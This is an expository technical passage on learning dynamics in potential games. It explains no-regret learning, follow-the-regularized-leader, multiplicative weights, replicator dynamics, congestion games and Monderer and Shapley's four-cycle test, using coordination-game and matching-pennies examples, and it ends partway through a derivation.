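# Learning dynamics in potential games: why they converge where other games cycle

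## What does it mean for players to learn, and for their play to settle?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people choose at once. Its best-known prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This definition does not specify how players would reach an equilibrium, so since the 1950s some game theorists have studied simple learning rules that might lead them to one. Players following such a rule play the game many times, keep a record of what has worked well, and shift towards it. In some games they end up at an equilibrium, but in others their strategies cycle forever, even though everyone uses the same rule and an equilibrium exists.

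The clearest results on whether learning settles concern potential games. In these games, when one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Drivers choosing among congested roads play such a game. Any profitable change by one player raises the potential, so learning is like many people climbing the same hill. Whether play settles at an equilibrium depends on the learning rule, the size of the steps, and what counts as settling.

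### Two games

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. We will use two small examples throughout.

In the coordination game, two players each choose A or B. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's payoff is the reverse. The payoffs always add to zero, so this is a zero-sum game.

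Players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and it is interior if every action has positive probability. In both games, two numbers describe play completely. The first player (the matcher in matching pennies) chooses A or heads with probability *x*, and the second player does so with probability *y*.

A learning player responds to the payoff vector, which lists each action's expected payoff against the others' current strategies. In the coordination game, the first player's payoff vector is (2*y*, 1 − *y*). In matching pennies, the matcher's is (2*y* − 1, 1 − 2*y*) and the other player's is (1 − 2*x*, 2*x* − 1). A player's payoff vector does not depend on that player's own strategy.

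At a Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses has the highest payoff in that player's payoff vector. The coordination game has three equilibria. Two of them, (A, A) and (B, B), are pure, meaning that nobody randomizes. At the third, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, so 2*y* equals 1 − *y* and both players are indifferent between A and B. Each earns 2/3, less than at either pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time.

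### Regret

A player may not know the other players' payoffs, or even that there are other players. Regret is a yardstick that works in such ignorance. It measures how much more the player would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, with everyone else's choices left as they were:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{i,a}(x^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(x^t).$$

Here $v_{i,a}(x^t)$ is the payoff of action *a* to player *i* in round *t*, and $u_i(x^t)$ is the payoff of the strategy the player actually used. The comparison ignores how the others might have reacted to a different choice. A no-regret rule brings the average regret, Reg/*T*, to zero or below as *T* grows, whatever the others do.

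Always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far fails this test. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule fails it. An adversary who can predict the player's next action sets its payoff to 0 and the payoff of all other actions to 1. After *n* rounds the player has earned nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned *n*/2 or more. A player can pass the test by randomizing. If a player with *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 makes each action's probability grow exponentially with its past payoffs, at a suitably tuned rate, the expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln *k* / *n*). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is less than 0.017.

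When every player has vanishing regret, the average distribution of play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The average distribution gives the expected frequency of each combination of actions over all rounds, given the players' strategies. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action. The convergence follows almost directly from the definition of regret, since low average regret means that no fixed action would have done much better. If each player's total regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, the average distribution comes within ε of the set after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) recall in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*.

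A coarse correlated equilibrium can correlate the players' choices, which independent mixed strategies cannot do. In the coordination game, suppose a fair coin picks (A, A) or (B, B) for both players. Each earns 1.5 on average. A player who always played A instead would average 1, and one who always played B would average 0.5. The coin is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, though no Nash equilibrium produces the same distribution. Matching pennies has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Either player can earn at least 0 by committing to the better reply to the other's average play, so in equilibrium both must earn at least 0. The payoffs sum to zero, so both earn exactly 0, and each must play heads and tails equally often, or the other could gain by committing to one side. These conditions hold only when each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4.

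### Follow-the-regularized-leader

The main family of no-regret rules repairs the naive one by adding a penalty. Follow-the-regularized-leader, or FTRL, has a player choose the mixed strategy that maximizes cumulative payoff minus a convex function *h*, the regularizer:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\arg\max_{x}\Big\{\Big\langle x,\ \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}v_i(x^\tau)\Big\rangle-\frac{1}{\eta}\,h(x)\Big\}.$$

The angle brackets denote the expected total, which is the sum of each action's cumulative payoff weighted by its probability. The step size, or learning rate, is η. A small η makes the penalty heavy and the player slow to move. As η grows without limit, the penalty disappears and the rule becomes fictitious play, an older name for following the leader, which has no regret guarantee. Choosing η involves a trade-off because the standard regret bound has one term that shrinks as η grows and another that grows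 with it. Players who want their regret to vanish over an unlimited horizon usually decrease η over time.

Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small and study FTRL in continuous time. Each player then keeps a vector of scores *y* that accumulates the payoff vector, and a choice map *Q* turns scores into a strategy:

$$y_i(t)=y_i(0)+\int_0^t v_i(x(s))\,ds,\qquad x_i(t)=Q(y_i(t))=\arg\max_x\{\langle y_i(t),x\rangle-h(x)\}.$$

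In this setting, *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) bounds a player's average regret at time *t* by Ω/*t*, where Ω is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the regularizer. If the player's scores all start at zero, the bound holds against any continuous play by the others.

Two regularizers account for most of the literature. One is negative entropy, the sum of *x*ₐ ln *x*ₐ over the actions *a*. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another cannot help, so the quantity *y*ₐ − (ln *x*ₐ + 1)/η must be the same for every action. Solving for *x*ₐ gives

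$$x_a=\frac{e^{\eta y_a}}{\sum_b e^{\eta y_b}}.$$

Each round adds one payoff to the exponent. The new probability of an action is therefore its old probability times $e^{\eta v_a}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the multiplicative weights update (MWU), also called exponential weights or Hedge.

Its continuous-time version comes from the same formula with η = 1. Taking logarithms, ln *x*ₐ equals *y*ₐ minus a term common to all actions, and differentiating over time yields

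$$\dot x_a=x_a\Big(v_a-\sum_b x_b v_b\Big).$$

An action's share grows at the rate by which it beats the player's average payoff. Biologists know this equation as the replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which the shares belong to types in a population. In the coordination game it reads

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(3y-1),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(3x-1),$$

and in matching pennies

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(4y-2),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(2-4x).$$

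The other standard regularizer is half the squared Euclidean norm, ½Σ*x*ₐ². Completing the square shows that maximizing ⟨*y*, *x*⟩ − ½‖*x*‖² is the same as minimizing the distance between *x* and *y*, so the player projects the score vector onto the set of probability distributions and plays the closest point. With two actions and scaled scores η*y*, the probability of A is ½ plus half of A's lead in scaled score, cut off at 0 and 1.

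The entropy regularizer becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so under MWU every action keeps a positive probability at all finite times. The Euclidean regularizer's slope stays finite there, so probabilities can reach zero. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) shows that a trajectory may then drop an action, take it up again later, and go on doing so indefinitely. The probability of a strictly dominated action, one with a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the other players do, decays exponentially under the entropy regularizer but reaches zero in finite time under the Euclidean one.

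Mirror descent, a family of rules that includes gradient ascent, is closely related to FTRL. Its rules step from the current strategy along the current payoff vector and need no running total. If the regularizer is as steep at the boundary as entropy, the two families coincide, so MWU belongs to both. With the Euclidean regularizer, they differ at the boundary. Suppose a player uses only A, B's cumulative payoff trails A's by 3, and B's payoff is now 1 higher than A's. Projected gradient ascent with step size 1 moves immediately to an equal mix of A and B, while Euclidean FTRL reduces B's deficit to 2 and leaves B unused.

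### A few rounds by hand

If both players start the coordination game at *x* = *y* = 0.4 and use MWU with step size 1, each faces the payoff vector (0.8, 0.6). The weight on A becomes 0.4 × e^0.8 ≈ 0.890 and the weight on B becomes 0.6 × e^0.6 ≈ 1.093. Dividing by their sum gives a new probability of A of about 0.449 for both players. A now gives each player a higher payoff than before, because the other has moved towards it, so the next step is larger.

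Suppose play in matching pennies starts at *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5. The other player shows heads half the time, so heads and tails both give the matcher a payoff of 0, and *x* stays the same. The matcher leans towards heads, so the other player's payoff vector is (−0.2, 0.2). The other player's weights become 0.5 × e^−0.2 and 0.5 × e^0.2, and *y* falls to about 0.401. The matcher then has a reason to shift away from heads in the next round.

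| Round | Coordination game, *x* = *y* | Matching pennies, *x* | Matching pennies, *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.600 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.503 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.856 | 0.180 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.166 | 0.766 |

The players in the coordination game are moving toward (A, A). The players in matching pennies are circling the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5), and after five rounds they are further from it than when they began.

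These figures assume that each player learns the expected payoff of every action against the other's mixed strategy. In actual play, a player sees only the coin that the other shows, so the strategies follow a random path. *Games Played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) studies this version with a constant step size. The strategies still converge with probability one to a pure equilibrium in coordination games with positive payoffs when the players agree and 0 otherwise, and they still cannot converge in games like matching pennies.

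### Senses of "converge"

Papers on learning use the word for several different properties, and some apparent disagreements between theorems come down to this.

A player's average strategy over time may converge even when the strategies themselves do not. Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies actually played converge, which is what matters to anyone who needs the system to stabilize. For exponential weights in general games, most findings about the last iterate are negative, and *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) describes many findings of oscillation and chaos.

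Even the last iterate may approach a set of points without converging to any one of them. In optimization, Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet's *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure* points out that the value of an objective can converge while the sequence producing it does not, since a method might alternate forever between two points of equal value. Shrinking steps prevent this alternation but still allow drift. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth function on which steepest ascent sweeps up and down ever more slowly as it nears a line segment. The distance to the segment and the incentive to move both go to zero, but the path never converges to a point. This cannot happen in the coordination game, because its equilibria are three separate points and a path with shrinking steps has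 to stay near one of them. Other games have whole segments of equilibria, for instance when one player earns 1 whatever happens, so that every mixture suits that player equally well. In those games, a theorem that play converges to the set of equilibria does not guarantee that it settles on one of them.

Where play settles also depends on where it starts. Under the replicator dynamics, an action with probability zero keeps probability zero. If a coordination game starts with one player surely on A and the other surely on B, it stays there with both earning nothing, although either could gain by switching. Theorems about these dynamics therefore assume interior starts, where every action has positive probability. Even some interior starts lead to the mixed equilibrium instead of (A, A) or (B, B). Dividing one of the coordination game's two equations by the other and integrating shows that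 *x*(1 − *x*)² / (*y*(1 − *y*)²) stays constant along a trajectory. Play converges to the mixed equilibrium if this ratio is 1 and *x* and *y* start on opposite sides of 1/3, as with *x* = 0.5 and *y* ≈ 0.191. These starts form a curve, and a small change that moves the start off it sends play to (A, A) or (B, B). The curve has no area, so a start drawn at random misses it with probability one, which is what "from almost every start" means.

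"Global convergence" also refers to starting points. It means that play reaches an equilibrium (or, in optimization, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions) wherever it begins, not that it reaches the highest value of the potential. Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet call the phrase a misnomer for this reason. The global result in Sandholm's *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (2000) covers games with a continuum of players and adjustment processes that come to rest only at equilibria, and it allows for equilibria that do not maximize the potential. The same thing can happen with two players in the coordination game. From *x* = *y* = 0.3, the payoff is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so MWU moves both players towards B, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

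### Why vanishing regret does not decide the matter

No-regret rules guarantee vanishing regret against any opponent, but this does not ensure that play settles. In matching pennies, vanishing regret drives the average distribution of play to the only coarse correlated equilibrium, which puts probability one quarter on each outcome. Yet under FTRL in continuous time, the strategies themselves keep returning close to where they started. Mertikopoulos and colleagues stress that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can have equally good regret, so we cannot distinguish them by analyzing regret.

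Players with vanishing regret can fail to settle in potential games as well as in zero-sum games. In the coordination game, two players can alternate forever between (A, A) and (B, B). Each averages 1.5, while the best fixed action would have averaged 1, so neither has any regret. This happens when each player follows the alternating pattern as long as the other does, and switches to MWU with declining steps at the first departure. This rule has vanishing regret against every opponent, including those who depart from the pattern.

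Players can have low regret and still play badly or never settle. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret rules whose play converges to coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated actions. The players coordinate their use of several dominated actions, and no single fixed action does as well as the coordinated mixture. Swap regret is a stricter measure, which compares a player's record with the best way of replacing each action, wherever it occurred, by another. The same paper shows that even when total swap regret stays bounded, so that its average falls as fast as 1/*T*, play can be chaotic in very small games. A proof that learning settles therefore cannot rely on regret alone. It also has to use the structure of the game and the way the particular learning rule changes play in response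 to payoffs.

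## Which games have a potential, and how can one tell?

A potential provides structure that regret does not. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in *Potential Games* (1996), and later work mostly follows their definitions.

### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Let *a* be a pure profile, meaning one action for each player, and let (*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) be the profile that results when player *i* switches to *b*ᵢ and everyone else stays put. A function φ on the pure profiles is an exact potential if, for every player, profile and switch,

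$$u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})=\phi(b_i,a_{-i})-\phi(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The left side is the switching player's gain, and the right side is the change in φ. "Potential game" without a qualifier means a game with an exact potential. In the coordination game the two players always earn the same amount, so their common payoff is a potential.

Players in a potential game need not earn the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting adds exactly 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. It rises from 0 at mutual cooperation to 2 at mutual defection, even though both players end up worse off. This can happen because a potential tracks only how a player's payoff changes when that player alone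 switches.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, puts the definition in an equivalent form. A game has an exact potential if and only if every player's payoff splits into a common part and a part that the player cannot influence:

$$u_i(a)=\phi(a)+W_i(a_{-i}).$$

In a potential game, every player gets the same payoff, plus a bonus or fine that depends only on what the other players do. The bonus or fine affects how well off a player is but not which action the player prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the shared payoff is the number of defectors, and each player also gets a bonus of 2 if the other cooperates or a fine of 1 if the other defects.

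A weighted potential gives each player a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and the player's gain is *w*ᵢ times the change in φ. Players can therefore measure payoffs in different units. If the first player in the coordination game counts payoffs in dollars and the second in dimes, the second player's numbers are ten times larger, although nobody's incentives have changed. The game no longer has an exact potential, but it has a weighted one with weights 1 and 10.

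An ordinal potential only has to move in the same direction as a player's payoff when that player switches actions. Suppose defecting in a modified prisoner's dilemma gains the first player 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, and gains the second player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The number of defectors is an ordinal potential because it rises with every profitable switch, but no potential can match the sizes of the gains, even with a separate weight for each player. An ordinal potential is enough to analyze players who switch between pure actions. It helps little with learning rules that adjust probabilities, because an action's advantage against a randomizing opponent is an average of gains and losses, and the sign of that average depends on their sizes.

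### The four-step test

Monderer and Shapley showed how to tell from the payoffs alone whether a game has an exact potential. The test uses two players, two actions for each, and fixed actions for everyone else. The first player switches actions, then the second switches, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. The game has an exact potential if and only if the moving players' gains over these four steps sum to zero for every choice of the two players, their actions, and the others' fixed actions.

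| Step | Prisoner's dilemma, from (cooperate, cooperate) | Gain | Matching pennies, from (heads, tails) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player defects | 1 | Matcher switches to tails | 2 |
| 2 | Second player defects | 1 | Other player switches to heads | 2 |
| 3 | First player cooperates again | −1 | Matcher returns to heads | 2 |
| 4 | Second player cooperates again | −1 | Other player returns to tails | 2 |
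| Sum | | 0 | | 8 |

Matching pennies fails the test because all four moves in the cycle are profitable, so a potential would have to rise four times and return to its starting value. The game therefore has no weighted or ordinal potential either.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If φ exists, the four gains are the changes in φ around a loop, and these cancel. For the other direction, the idea is to build φ by adding up gains along a path. With two players, choose a starting profile (*a*⁰, *b*⁰) and define

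$$\phi(a,b)=\big[u_1(a,b^0)-u_1(a^0,b^0)\big]+\big[u_2(a,b)-u_2(a,b^0)\big].$$

This is the first player's gain from moving to *a*, followed by the second player's gain from moving to *b*. When the second player switches, φ changes by that player's gain, because only the term *u*₂(*a*, *b*) moves. When the first player switches from *a* to *a*′, φ changes by

$$\big[u_1(a',b^0)-u_1(a,b^0)\big]+\big[u_2(a',b)-u_2(a',b^0)\big]-\big[u_2(a,b)-u_2(a,b^0)\big].$$

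These are three of the four gains on the loop through (*a*, *b*⁰), (*a*′, *b*⁰), (*a*′, *b*) and (*a*, *b*). Since all four sum to zero, the three add up to *u*₁(*a*′, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*, *b*), which is the first player's gain. With more players, one can turn any path between two profiles into any other by swapping neighbouring moves, and each swap changes the total by the sum around one four-step loop. If all those sums are zero, every path between the two profiles gives the same total.

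Two players with ten actions each have 45 pairs of actions apiece, which makes 2,025 loops to check. Sandholm credits Yohei Hino with showing that it is enough to list each player's actions in some order and check the loops that use neighbouring actions. Loops between distant actions are sums of these smaller ones, so only 81 equations need checking.

By the same count, potential games are rare. A game of this size has 200 payoffs, and the potential games form a subspace with 119 dimensions, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have an exact potential with probability zero. *Regular Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) describes a nested series of classes, from games with identical payoffs through exact and weighted potential games to all games, in which each class has measure zero within the next. Two-by-two games are an exception because they have only one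 equation to satisfy, and a suitable ratio of weights solves it, giving a weighted potential, whenever the two players' own gains around the loop have opposite signs. With independently drawn payoffs, that happens half the time.

A game that fails the test can still have a potential component. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) recall in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* that any finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. Matching pennies is an example of a harmonic game.

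### Congestion games

Potential games would be a curiosity if they arose only by luck, but Robert Rosenthal had found a large natural family of them in 1973. In a congestion game there is a set of resources, such as roads, and each action is a set of resources to use, such as a route. The cost of resource *e* to each of its users is *c*ₑ(*k*) when *k* players use it, and a player pays the sum of the costs of the resources in the chosen set. Rosenthal's potential is

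$$\Phi(a)=\sum_{e}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell_e(a)}c_e(k),$$

where ℓₑ(*a*) is the number of players using *e*. We can think of the users of each road arriving one after another, with each paying the delay at the moment of arrival. Φ is the total they would pay. Because players want low costs, they push Φ down, and −Φ is a potential in the sense above.

Suppose one driver leaves a road with ℓ users and joins one with *m* users. The sum for the old road loses its last term, *c*(ℓ), which was the driver's cost there. The sum for the new road gains the term *c*(*m* + 1), which is the driver's cost on that road. Nothing changes on roads shared by both routes. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in the driver's own cost, whoever the driver is.

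Suppose three drivers choose between a narrow road, which takes 10*k* minutes with *k* cars on it, and a wide but longer road, which takes 20 + 2*k* minutes.

| Drivers on narrow road | Minutes on narrow road | Minutes on wide road | Potential Φ | Total minutes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 26 | 72 | 78 |
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 56 | 58 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 52 | 62 |
| 3 | 30 | – | 60 | 90 |

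If all three start on the wide road, a driver who moves to the narrow road cuts the trip from 26 minutes to 10. The 16 minutes saved equal the fall in Φ from 72 to 56. A second driver who moves saves 4 minutes, and Φ falls to 52. The third would lose 8 minutes by moving, so play stops there. Total driving time is lowest with one driver on the narrow road, but that is not an equilibrium, because either driver on the wide road would save time by joining the first.

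Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. The proof splits each payoff into φ(*a*) and *W*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ), as before, and constructs artificial resources to produce each part. The first part needs one resource for every profile *a*, and each action uses all the resources whose profile includes it. All players use the resource for *a* only when they play *a*. Its cost is −φ(*a*) when everyone uses it and zero otherwise, so every player receives φ(*a*). The second part needs one resource for each player *i* and each combination of the others' actions. Player *i* always uses it, and any other player uses it exactly when their action differs from the one in that combination. Player *i* is therefore alone on it exactly when the others play that combination. Its cost is −*W*ᵢ for a lone user and zero otherwise. Unlike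 travel times on roads, the costs of these resources can be negative or fall as more players use them.

With a continuum of players, each too small to affect anyone else, a potential can be defined by derivatives instead of individual switches. In Sandholm's work on such games, a potential is a function of the shares of players using each strategy, and its partial derivative with respect to a share is the payoff of that strategy. If payoffs are smooth, such a function exists when adding users of one strategy changes the payoff of a second exactly as much as adding users of the second changes the payoff of the first. Two routes meet this condition because they interact only through the streets they share. Rosenthal's inner sum becomes an integral of the cost function from 0 to the amount of traffic. If a single population chooses between only two strategies, there is always a potential, since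 the state is a point on a line. The equivalence with congestion games no longer holds, however, because the known constructions need a number of resources that grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Moving one at a time

Suppose that players in a finite game with potential φ switch actions one at a time for as long as somebody can gain by switching, and that each switch is to any better action, not necessarily the best. Each switch raises φ, so play can never return to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must stop, and it can stop only where nobody gains by switching, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley named this guarantee that switching ends the finite improvement property. Every finite potential game therefore has at least one pure equilibrium, and the profile with the highest potential is always one.

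The argument uses only the direction in which φ changes, so it also covers weighted and ordinal potentials. The converse nearly holds. If every sequence of improving moves in a finite game ends, we can score each profile as minus the length of the longest such sequence starting there. Every profitable switch then raises the score by at least 1. This score may not be an ordinal potential, but only because it can also change when a switch leaves the player's payoff the same.

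The equilibrium the players reach can depend on who moves first. If the coordination game starts at (A, B), a move by the second player leads to (A, A), and a move by the first leads to (B, B). The proof also does not guarantee a short path, because it limits the number of moves only by the number of profiles, which doubles with each additional player who has two actions. In *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) give strong evidence that no algorithm can quickly find even a mixed equilibrium in every congestion game.

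### Moving all at once

The guarantee disappears if players move simultaneously. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 minutes per car on it. If both take the north road, each spends 20 minutes and would spend 10 on the empty south road. Both switch, find themselves sharing the south road, and switch back. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) uses this example to explain why learners who react too strongly can fail to converge in a potential game. Φ is 30 when the drivers share a road and 20 when they don't. If only one driver switched, Φ would fall by 10, but when both switch, it stays at 30.

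In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) study two-player games in which both players best-respond to each other's previous action. They draw the potential of every action profile independently from a continuous distribution. They show that if the players have enough actions, play falls into a cycle of length two within 16 rounds with probability at least 99 percent.

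Simultaneous play between two people is equivalent to two separate games of taking turns. The first player's action in round 1 depends only on the second player's action in round 0, and it determines the second player's action in round 2. The other chain begins with the first player's action in round 0, and the two chains don't affect each other. Within each chain the players alternate, so the potential rises until the chain stops at a pure equilibrium. If both chains stop at the same equilibrium, play converges. If one stops at (*a*, *b*) and the other at (*a*′, *b*′), the actual play alternates between (*a*, *b*′) and (*a*′, *b*). In the example with two roads, each chain ends with the drivers on different roads, but in every round of actual play both drivers are on the same road.

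With three players, each best reply depends on the other two players' actions, so the chains no longer separate. In simulations of games with three or more players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best replies reached an equilibrium with probability approaching one as the number of actions grew, but they have a proof only for two players.

### The potential of a mixed profile

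Rules such as MWU adjust probabilities, so they need a potential defined for mixed strategies. The natural choice is the expected value of φ when the players randomize independently:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{a}\phi(a)\prod_{j}x_{j,a_j}.$$

For the coordination game this gives φ(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Each term of the sum contains exactly one probability from each player, so φ is linear in each player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Functions with this property are called multilinear, and φ is the multilinear extension of the potential.

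Its derivatives are easy to read off. Collecting the terms that contain *x*ᵢ,ᵦ, the probability that player *i* puts on action *b*, gives

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial x_{i,b}}(x)=\phi(b,x_{-i})=v_{i,b}(x)-W_i(x_{-i}).$$

The derivative of the expected potential φ with respect to the probability that player *i* plays action *b* is the expected potential when *i* plays *b* for certain. This equals the expected payoff of *b* minus a term that is the same for all of player *i*'s actions. Each player's payoff vector is therefore the partial gradient of φ with respect to that player's strategy, up to a constant added to every entry.

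In the coordination game, the derivatives 2*y* and 1 − *y* equal the first player's payoffs, so the constant is zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the second player defects with probability *y*, the first player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting are 2 − 2*y* and 3 − 2*y*, while the derivatives of φ are *y* and 1 + *y*. Each payoff minus the corresponding derivative is 2 − 3*y*. The constant has no effect on behaviour, because a player who puts more probability on one action must take the same amount from others. Swenson and colleagues conclude that a potential game has the same best replies, including mixed ones, as a game in which every player receives φ.

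This lets us calculate how φ begins to change when several players adjust at once. If play moves from *x* in the direction of another profile *x*′, then

$$\big\langle\nabla\phi(x),\,x'-x\big\rangle=\sum_i\big[u_i(x'_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

Legacci and colleagues use a version of this identity to define potential games directly on mixed strategies. The slope of the potential φ is the sum of the gains each player would make by moving alone, so learning rules that take small steps towards better payoffs increase φ.

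The size of the step matters, as the two drivers show. Suppose both start on the north road and both move a fraction *s* of their probability to the south road. They share a road with probability (1 − *s*)² + *s*², so the expected value of Φ is 30 − 20*s*(1 − *s*). It falls at first at a rate of 20, the sum of the 10 minutes each driver could save by switching alone. It reaches its low point of 25 when both drivers pick a road at random, then climbs back to 30 when both have switched completely. Simultaneous best replies make both drivers switch completely, so they overshoot the low point every time.

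The same identity characterizes the equilibria. A profile *x* is a first-order stationary point of φ if the slope ⟨∇φ(*x*), *x*′ − *x*⟩ is zero or negative for every other profile *x*′, so that φ does not begin to rise in any direction that the strategy space allows. In a potential game, these points are exactly the Nash equilibria:

- If *x* is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by moving alone. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, and so is the slope.
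- If *x* is stationary, choose any *x*′ that differs from *x* only in player *i*'s strategy. The sum has one nonzero term at most, player *i*'s gain, and it cannot be positive. Since this holds for every player and every deviation, *x* is a Nash equilibrium.

In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) call this equivalence well known and prove it for networks of players with two actions each. They refer to stationary points as Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points.

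A stationary point of the potential need not be a maximum. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, where *x* and *y* are both 1/3, the potential is 2/3. If the players change their probabilities of A by *s* and *t*, the potential becomes 2/3 + 3*st*, which rises when *s* and *t* have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs, so the equilibrium is a saddle. More generally, no equilibrium at which a player randomizes can be a strict local maximum of φ, because that player is indifferent among the actions in use, and shifting probability between them leaves φ unchanged.

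## Why does regularized learning climb the potential?

As players adjust their strategies, the potential changes at a rate equal to the sum of the rates at which each player's payoff would change if the others kept their strategies fixed. To prove that learning climbs the potential, it is therefore enough to show that FTRL never moves a player's strategy in a direction that lowers that player's payoff against the others' current strategies.

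### One learner at a time

Suppose a player has scores *y* at one moment and *y*⁺ a little later, and plays *x* and then *x*⁺. Each strategy was the best one for its own scores, after the penalty:

$$\langle y,x\rangle-h(x)\ \ge\ \langle y,x^+\rangle-h(x^+),\qquad \langle y^+,x^+\rangle-h(x^+)\ \ge\ \langle y^+,x\rangle-h(x).$$

If we add the two inequalities, the penalties cancel and what remains is ⟨*y*⁺ − *y*, *x*⁺ − *x*⟩ ≥ 0. Over a short time *dt* the scores change by *v*ᵢ *dt* and the strategy by *ẋ*ᵢ *dt*, so

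$$\langle v_i(x),\dot x_i\rangle\ge 0.$$

The left side is the rate at which the player's own movement raises their payoff. The inequality holds in every game and for every regularizer.

To find the size of this gain as well as its sign, consider the value of the player's maximization problem as a function of the scores:

$$h^*(y)=\max_x\{\langle y,x\rangle-h(x)\}.$$

For each fixed *x*, the expression in braces is a straight-line function of *y*, and the maximum of straight-line functions is convex. If the score of action *a* rises by a small ε, the maximum rises by ε*x*ₐ, because the player already puts probability *x*ₐ on that action and re-optimizing adds only a second-order gain. The strategy is therefore the gradient of a convex function of the scores, *x* = ∇*h*\*(*y*). For the entropy regularizer with step size 1, *h*\*(*y*) = log Σ*e*^{*y*ₐ}, and its derivatives are the MWU probabilities.

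Let *H*ᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of player *i*'s function *h*ᵢ\*. Its entry for actions *a* and *b* is the speed at which the probability of *a* changes as the score of *b* rises. Since the scores move along the payoff vector, *ẋ*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the potential:

$$\dot\phi=\sum_i\langle\nabla_i\phi,\dot x_i\rangle=\sum_i\langle v_i,\dot x_i\rangle=\sum_i v_i^{\top}H_i\,v_i\ \ge\ 0.$$

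The second equality holds because ∇ᵢφ and *v*ᵢ differ only by a constant added to every entry, which drops out. Each term in the last sum is a quadratic form, which is nonnegative because *h*ᵢ\* is convex.

Each player contributes a separate term with a separate matrix, so the players can use different regularizers. They can also use different constant step sizes, since a step size only rescales the regularizer. In a game with a weighted potential, the same calculation holds with each term divided by that player's weight.

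With the Euclidean regularizer, *h*\* has no second derivative at the moments when an action enters or leaves use. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid needing one by using a known property of projections, that ⟨*y*⁺ − *y*, *x*⁺ − *x*⟩ is at least the squared distance between *x* and *x*⁺. Under Euclidean FTRL the potential therefore rises at least as fast as the squared speed of play. They also note that in discrete time the potential is guaranteed to rise only if the learning rate is small enough.

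### The replicator dynamics and the variance of payoffs

For the entropy regularizer the entries of *H*ᵢ are *x*ₐ(1 − *x*ₐ) on the diagonal and −*x*ₐ*x*ᵦ elsewhere. The quadratic form becomes

$$v_i^{\top}H_i\,v_i=\sum_a x_{i,a}v_{i,a}^2-\Big(\sum_a x_{i,a}v_{i,a}\Big)^2,$$

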